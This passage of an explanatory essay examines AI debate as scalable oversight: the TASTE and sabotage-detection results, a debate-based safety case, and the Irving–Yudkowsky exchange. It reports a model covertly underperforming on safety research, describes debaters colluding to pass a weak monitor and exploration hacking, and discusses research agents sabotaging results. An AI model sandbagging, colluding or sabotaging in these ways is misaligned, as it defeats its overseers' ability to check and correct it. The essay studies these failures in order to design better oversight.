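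The collaboration was small, and the institute recruited people who already disagreed, so it can't show how experts in general would respond. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), the journal version in *Risk Analysis*, presents the collaboration as an exploration of the method's limits. Two months of organised discussion failed to bring the groups together, so the common explanation that people disagree only because they haven't heard each other's arguments probably doesn't apply to them.

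### Two exchanges in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in an open letter, saying that in-person debates seem confrontational and not truth-seeking. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that they are "confrontational and bad for truth-seeking". He wrote that he had wanted one as a legal substitute for a duel, because he thought Pinker's public statements on AI were dishonourable.

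Two years earlier, Alexander had said that he learned more from watching the 15 hours of the COVID-19 debate than he would have from 15 hours of research. The two opinions are compatible because Wilf and Miller had weeks to prepare, judges who checked what they said, and several hours of questions per session. A speaker on a stage, with an hour or two and an audience to please, can make many bad arguments without being caught.

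In a written debate with Alexander, Pinker objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He argued that any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can know only what it has observed. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that he needed no deeper theory. No test result would settle this part of the debate, because both men could accept every result and still disagree about what to call it.

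Alexander and Pinker's old predictions are easier to judge. In 2022, language models failed at sums such as adding one trophy to two. By Alexander's account, he expected larger models to overcome this and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could do such sums, and a later OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. These results count against Pinker's doubt about larger models, though not necessarily against his view that AI will not be dangerous.

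The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel had the opposite experience with a planned debate in November 2026 between Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026) writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the two agreed on much more than he had expected. They differed mainly over an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research until they are better than any human expert. Erdil put the chance of one before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%.

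Both thought this a fairly small difference. They said that even at 20%, society needs a serious plan, and the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need China to agree to a treaty. They also disagreed about how AI systems that far outnumber and outthink people would treat humans, and about how reassuring it is that current systems mostly seem nice.

A judge would have added little here and might have done harm. A contest with a winner would have given each man a reason to defend his number and play down how much he agreed with the other. But nobody in the room was there to challenge the points they agreed on.

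### Disputes that no judge can settle yet

Kokotajlo and Erdil will know by 2029 whether the explosion has happened, but that will be only weak evidence of whose judgement was better, because a single forecast rarely settles an argument between two people who were both unsure. Suppose Kokotajlo's estimate is exactly 50% and Erdil's is 20%. If the explosion happens, Kokotajlo will have given it 2.5 times the probability that Erdil did. If it doesn't, Erdil will have given that outcome 80% and Kokotajlo 50%, which is 1.6 times as much. An observer who trusted them equally beforehand should then have 62% confidence in Erdil's view.

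The forecasters' dispute is harder to settle. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, the skeptical group will have given that outcome a 99.88% probability and the concerned group 80%, so an undecided observer's confidence in the skeptical group would rise only from 50% to about 56%. If the catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to judge. Judges ruling today would have to compare arguments about a world nobody has seen, and their verdicts would mostly reflect which side's general outlook they share.

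In the COVID-19 debate, both sides had largely the same evidence about a past event but could not agree on how much weight to give it. Alexander compared the estimates of six people: the two debaters, the two judges, himself and another viewer. The estimates spanned 23 orders of magnitude, mostly because of Miller's joke. Among the four people with no money at stake, the odds in favour of an animal origin still ranged from 17:1 to 1,300:1. All four favoured the same side, so the spread made no difference to the verdict. On a more evenly balanced question, that much variation between careful people would be enough to decide who wins.

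Alexander suggested a way to test Wilf's method without knowing the origin of the virus. Wilf could train five people in the method and have them analyse the same hard questions independently. If their answers differ widely, the method cannot settle disputes, whoever wins the debates. If they agree, an opponent would have more reason to take the answers seriously, though agreement would not prove them right. Wilf doubted that this would convince many people outside Alexander's circle, but said he had no better idea.

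## Using AI debate to judge AI-safety research

Safety researchers increasingly hand parts of their work to AI systems, and someone has to evaluate the results. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, points out that people who don't understand the science in a long report can't give useful feedback on it. Safety research is among the hardest subjects for a skeptic and a judge to assess, although evaluating such reports seems a natural use for them.

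Few claims in AI-safety research can be checked against a known answer. The cubic's minimum could be calculated, and a program's output can be tested. But the claim that a training method will still work on models far more capable than today's has no such test until those models exist, and by then it is rather late to discover that the method fails. A paper can also mislead readers without containing a false sentence, so checking every sentence would not be enough.

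Research is much easier to judge when the answers can be checked, as an example from economics shows. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, used AI to write 1,000 papers evaluating government policies, then tested how well language models find errors in such papers. They listed errors that can be checked definitively, such as data that did not come from the source the paper names. The first reasoning models caught around 30% of errors. About eighteen months later, in July 2026, one model caught 99% in papers with a single error each. Models did worse on papers with several errors, and their confidence was too unreliable for deciding when a person could skip the check.

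Debaters may also have a stake in the verdict. Suppose two copies of a model debate whether a weak monitor is good enough to use on models like them. A constant-sum reward makes them compete for points, but if both would have more freedom under the weak monitor, it doesn't remove their shared interest in having the monitor approved. The skeptic might then withhold its best objection. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra covertly underperforms on safety research tasks. Whatever the reason, a debater that did this would perform worst in debates about safety research, where judges most need help.

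The models in a debate can all make the same mistake. If the skeptic and the judge each overlook a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time, both miss it in 4% of cases if their oversights are independent, and in 20% if they always overlook it in the same cases. The rate is probably closer to 20% for copies of one model, or for models that learned from the same papers.

### Choosing between research proposals

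The most direct evidence on whether models can judge safety research comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which did not use debate. Models chose between the safety proposals in each of 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human.

The best model's score of 60% is 55 of the 92 pairs, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Because several models were tested, the chance that at least one would score that high by luck is greater than 4%. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

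A score below chance may be noise. If it isn't, the model fairly consistently prefers the proposals that experts like less, and using it to reward research would train other models to produce such proposals. Even a judge that is right 60% of the time would make many mistakes that a model in training could exploit.

The experts' labels are less reliable than an ordinary answer key. If people match them only 77% of the time, experts must often disagree about which proposal is better, and some proposals that look poor turn out well. A model could therefore lose marks for a correct judgment, and nobody can tell how often that happens without carrying out the research.

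A debate might help a judge with no taste in research if the skeptic could point to a specific flaw that the judge could check, for example that the proposed experiment would give the same result whether or not the hypothesis is true. But Elasky and colleagues found that a skeptic helped only when it could tell right from wrong better than the judge could alone. If the strongest models can hardly tell the better proposal from the worse one, a skeptic built from one of them could help only by pointing out flaws that don't depend on taste.

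### Looking for sabotage

Whether somebody has tampered with a piece of research is a question with a definite answer. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on this question in November, using Auditing Sabotage Bench, a test built from nine existing pieces of AI-safety research. The judge sees either a project's real code or a subtly sabotaged version and has to say which it is, a task people do badly.

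The researchers scored their judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of sabotaged projects a judge catches against the share of genuine ones it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging a project changes. The area equals the probability that the judge finds a randomly chosen sabotaged project more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

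Suppose a judge gives three sabotaged projects suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three genuine ones 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a sabotaged project with a genuine one. The 0.9 is above all three genuine scores, the 0.6 is above two and the 0.3 is above one, so the judge ranks six of the nine pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.67.

Debate gave little or no improvement over a judge working alone. Another method looked better. It used many agents in parallel, each investigating one narrow, well-defined way the research might have gone wrong. This scored about 0.09 higher than the lone judge, but Yudelson and colleagues say the difference is within noise. With nine projects of each kind there would be 81 pairs, and 0.09 would amount to about seven of them. A test would need about 120 projects of each kind to show that a judge scoring 0.79 is better than one scoring 0.70,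 if the two judges' errors were unrelated.

There is no solid evidence yet that either method works. Debate's failure isn't too surprising, because the judge could already see the code, and debate has mostly disappointed when the debaters have no hidden information to reveal. A debate also narrows quickly to one point, which is useful when the skeptic knows where the fault is. Here the hard part was presumably finding the fault, and many narrow searches check more places than one argument does. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's list of errors may also help find faults, since it tells the checker what to look for.

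A judge with a decent AUROC can still disappoint in practice, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common sabotage is. If one project in 100 is sabotaged, and a judge catches 80% of the sabotaged projects but wrongly flags 20% of the rest, it will flag about 21 projects in every 100, and only about one flag in 26 will be right. The judge might still be useful if people then read the flagged projects carefully, but people are also bad at spotting sabotage.

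### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), sets out what anyone would have to show to rely on debate for this kind of work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This hypothetical one concerns an AI research agent, slightly better than people, that works inside an AI company and might deliberately produce false results.

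The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send in a research question, and the agent has perhaps 12 hours to do what would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. A separate copy of the model, which can't run code, helps the developers plan and prioritise research. That copy would need its own safety argument, because it could mislead or manipulate the people it talks to.

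Debate trains the agent to be honest, which in this sketch means giving correct answers. The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game close to optimally.
2. An agent that plays this well is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays below a limit, ε, while the agent is at work.
4. An agent that is wrong no more often than ε can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

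**Playing well.** The two debaters have to reach an approximate equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing its policy. Developers can see when training stops producing improvements, but that doesn't show that the debaters have reached equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. One proposed test is to freeze the agent and keep training its opponent. If the agent's reward hardly drops, it probably wasn't holding much back. The sketch offers several other ideas, but Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model has explored properly.

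Experiments so far provide little support for this claim. Guan and Hou's small models barely learned prover–estimator debate, the protocol intended in the sketch. Kenton and colleagues' larger models learned a simpler game on mathematics, but their instructions and rewards gave them no obvious reason to hold back. A good result in that setting is therefore weak evidence about models that do have a reason to hold back.

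**Good play and correct answers.** Buhl and colleagues can't check the agent's answers directly without an answer key, so they compare debate with an imaginary process, M. M writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge rule on every branch. It would be far too large to run. The safety case has to show that a debate that follows a single branch gives nearly the same answer as M, and that M is nearly always right.

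Obfuscated arguments threaten the match with M, because M would expose a flaw that neither debater can find. There is now a proof that prover–estimator debate avoids them, but only for stable arguments, where small doubts about the parts can't overturn the whole. In the sketch, the protocol gives no answer to an unstable question. This is safe but not very useful if most research questions are unstable, which is still an open question. Irving adds that the proponent must also know how to correctly answer the claims it makes. He also thinks that later experiments on scalable oversight have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, so it isn't very reassuring that recent experiments seldom report them.

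M itself could be wrong, since some truths may not break down into steps. A debater could also change what a word means from one sub-claim to the next, as the dishonest debater did with "the iceberg", and a judge who sees only the last sub-claim would miss the change. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover–estimator debate doesn't include it.

Buhl and colleagues also need a limit on judges' systematic errors, both in people's judgement and in the model that imitates it. They hope that people are less biased about AI research than about moral or emotional questions, which seems reasonable. They suggest testing judges in fields such as mathematics, where the answers are known, but a judge could pass those tests and still be unable to tell which safety proposal is better. TASTE gives reason to worry about this, and Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of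 the hardest parts of the case.

**Staying honest at work.** A model can behave well on familiar questions and badly on new ones. Irving told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, an early DeepMind chatbot he worked on. It had learned not to say racist things when it answered factual questions, but after the team also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

To prevent this sort of drift, the developers in the sketch never stop training the agent. Debates assess every action it takes, and the developers retrain it on the results every k actions. This should correct new bad habits soon after they appear if the judge is sound, but more training also gives the agent more time to find any blind spot the judge has. A skeptic delayed that kind of decline considerably in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics runs, but an AI company whose agent does original research would have no answer key to show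 when the decline began.

**Surviving the remaining errors.** The last claim depends on the setting being low-stakes, meaning that no small number of decisions can do much damage. The sketch gives a bound on the total harm, up to a constant factor:

ρk√T + ρε′T

Here ρ is the most harm that one decision can do, T is the number of decisions, and ε′ is the error rate left after training. Dividing by T gives the average harm per decision, ρk/√T + ρε′. The first term comes from the delay before retraining and shrinks as the agent makes more decisions, while the second stays constant. With k = 100, a million decisions and an error rate of 1%, the two terms are 0.1ρ and 0.01ρ, so the delay still contributes ten times as much harm as the remaining errors. Total harm keeps growing with T, so if harm accumulates, a low average is reassuring only when ρ is very small.

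Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, then ask whether the agent could make enough of them in one run. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1%, and needs 30 bad actions to produce a convincing false paper. It would take ten bad actions on average, and if errors were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be less than one in a million. But a 1% error rate could also mean that 99 runs are flawless and every action in the hundredth run is bad. The average doesn't rule that out, so the case needs evidence about how errors cluster.

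As a further safeguard, another copy of the model, trained specially to check papers, debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate, it would pass five independent debates about once in 3,000 attempts. However, a sound paper with a 90% chance of passing each debate would pass all five only 59% of the time. Repeating the debate also doesn't help if a false paper passes because of something the judge never notices. Buhl and colleagues also admit that debates about whether a paper contains untrue claims may miss subtly misleading claims.

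Resetting the datacentre is supposed to stop the agent from spreading its sabotage over many runs. Yudelson and colleagues worry about this kind of slow damage, where no single paper matters much but a field gradually reaches the wrong conclusions. Identical copies of the agent might cause it without exchanging messages, if each can work out what the others would do.

Buhl and colleagues call their argument "not that strong with current techniques". It also doesn't cover high-stakes settings, where a single mistake could be disastrous and retraining would come too late. They hope that companies could use cautious early systems of this kind to do the research that makes later, more dangerous systems safe. This plan depends heavily on the quality of that research.

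### Yudkowsky and Irving on scalable oversight

In August 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who helped write both the 2018 debate proposal and the safety case, debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is probably the best-known pessimist about AI. They spoke for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference, as gustaf (2026) records in *Transcript*. Before discussing anything in depth, they took turns stating beliefs they thought the other might reject, and held a hand high or low to show how strongly they disagreed.

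Yudkowsky first said he expects superalignment, the task of making superhuman AI safe, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed how Irving's new research organisation, Resolution, hopes to help, before moving on to scalable oversight.

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky objected to schemes like debate, arguing that setting AIs against each other stops working once they are capable enough to coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. The debaters would then behave like a single agent, and the judge would hear only as much disagreement as suited them both. He also argued that people can't safely check the plans of a system much smarter than they are. The safety case tries to answer the first objection with exploration guarantees, which would show that neither debater is giving up reward by holding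 back against the other. Such guarantees would be a good answer, but nobody can provide them at present.

Irving is hardly more optimistic about the present state of debate. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, also in 2026, he said that nobody has a good solution to obfuscated arguments and that they could defeat any method of scalable oversight, not just debate. He said that "currently you absolutely cannot" prove that scalable oversight would work even for a simplified mathematical model of a superintelligence, one with a stock of superhuman rules of thumb.

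He also doubts that today's experiments tell us much about stronger systems. When current models argue back and forth, they lose accuracy after a couple of turns, whereas people can argue for hours and make dozens or hundreds of points. A superintelligent debater would presumably not have this problem, so an experiment with today's models, whether it succeeds or fails, is not testing the case that worries him. (It may also help to explain why extra turns have added so little in experiments.)

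Irving expects a sharp change when AI passes the level at which people can reliably supervise it. He compares this to Go, where a program that trains only against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a stronger one. A judge who stops improving is like the fixed opponent. He thinks the AI companies rely too much on good behaviour carrying over once AI passes that level. He recalls arguing about this with Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, at OpenAI around 2018.

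He differs from Yudkowsky on whether people can still do something about it. He thinks there may be a range of starting points from which a reasonably well-behaved model, helping to supervise its successors, would keep improving instead of getting worse. He doesn't claim to know that today's methods start inside that range. He also thinks AI development should slow down now, and that fewer than ten people, including company heads and a few national leaders, could bring that about if they agreed. Yudkowsky's doubts about human institutions apply as much to that hope as to the technical one.

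Resolution plans to put much of its effort into theory, which Irving says the AI companies hardly do. Part of his reason is that AI can speed up theory more easily than experiments, because a computer can check a proof. A checked proof avoids much of the difficulty of judging safety research, since it needs neither a judge with good taste nor honest debaters. But the proof applies only to a mathematical model of a superintelligence. Someone still has to decide whether a real system resembles that model closely enough, which a computer can't check.
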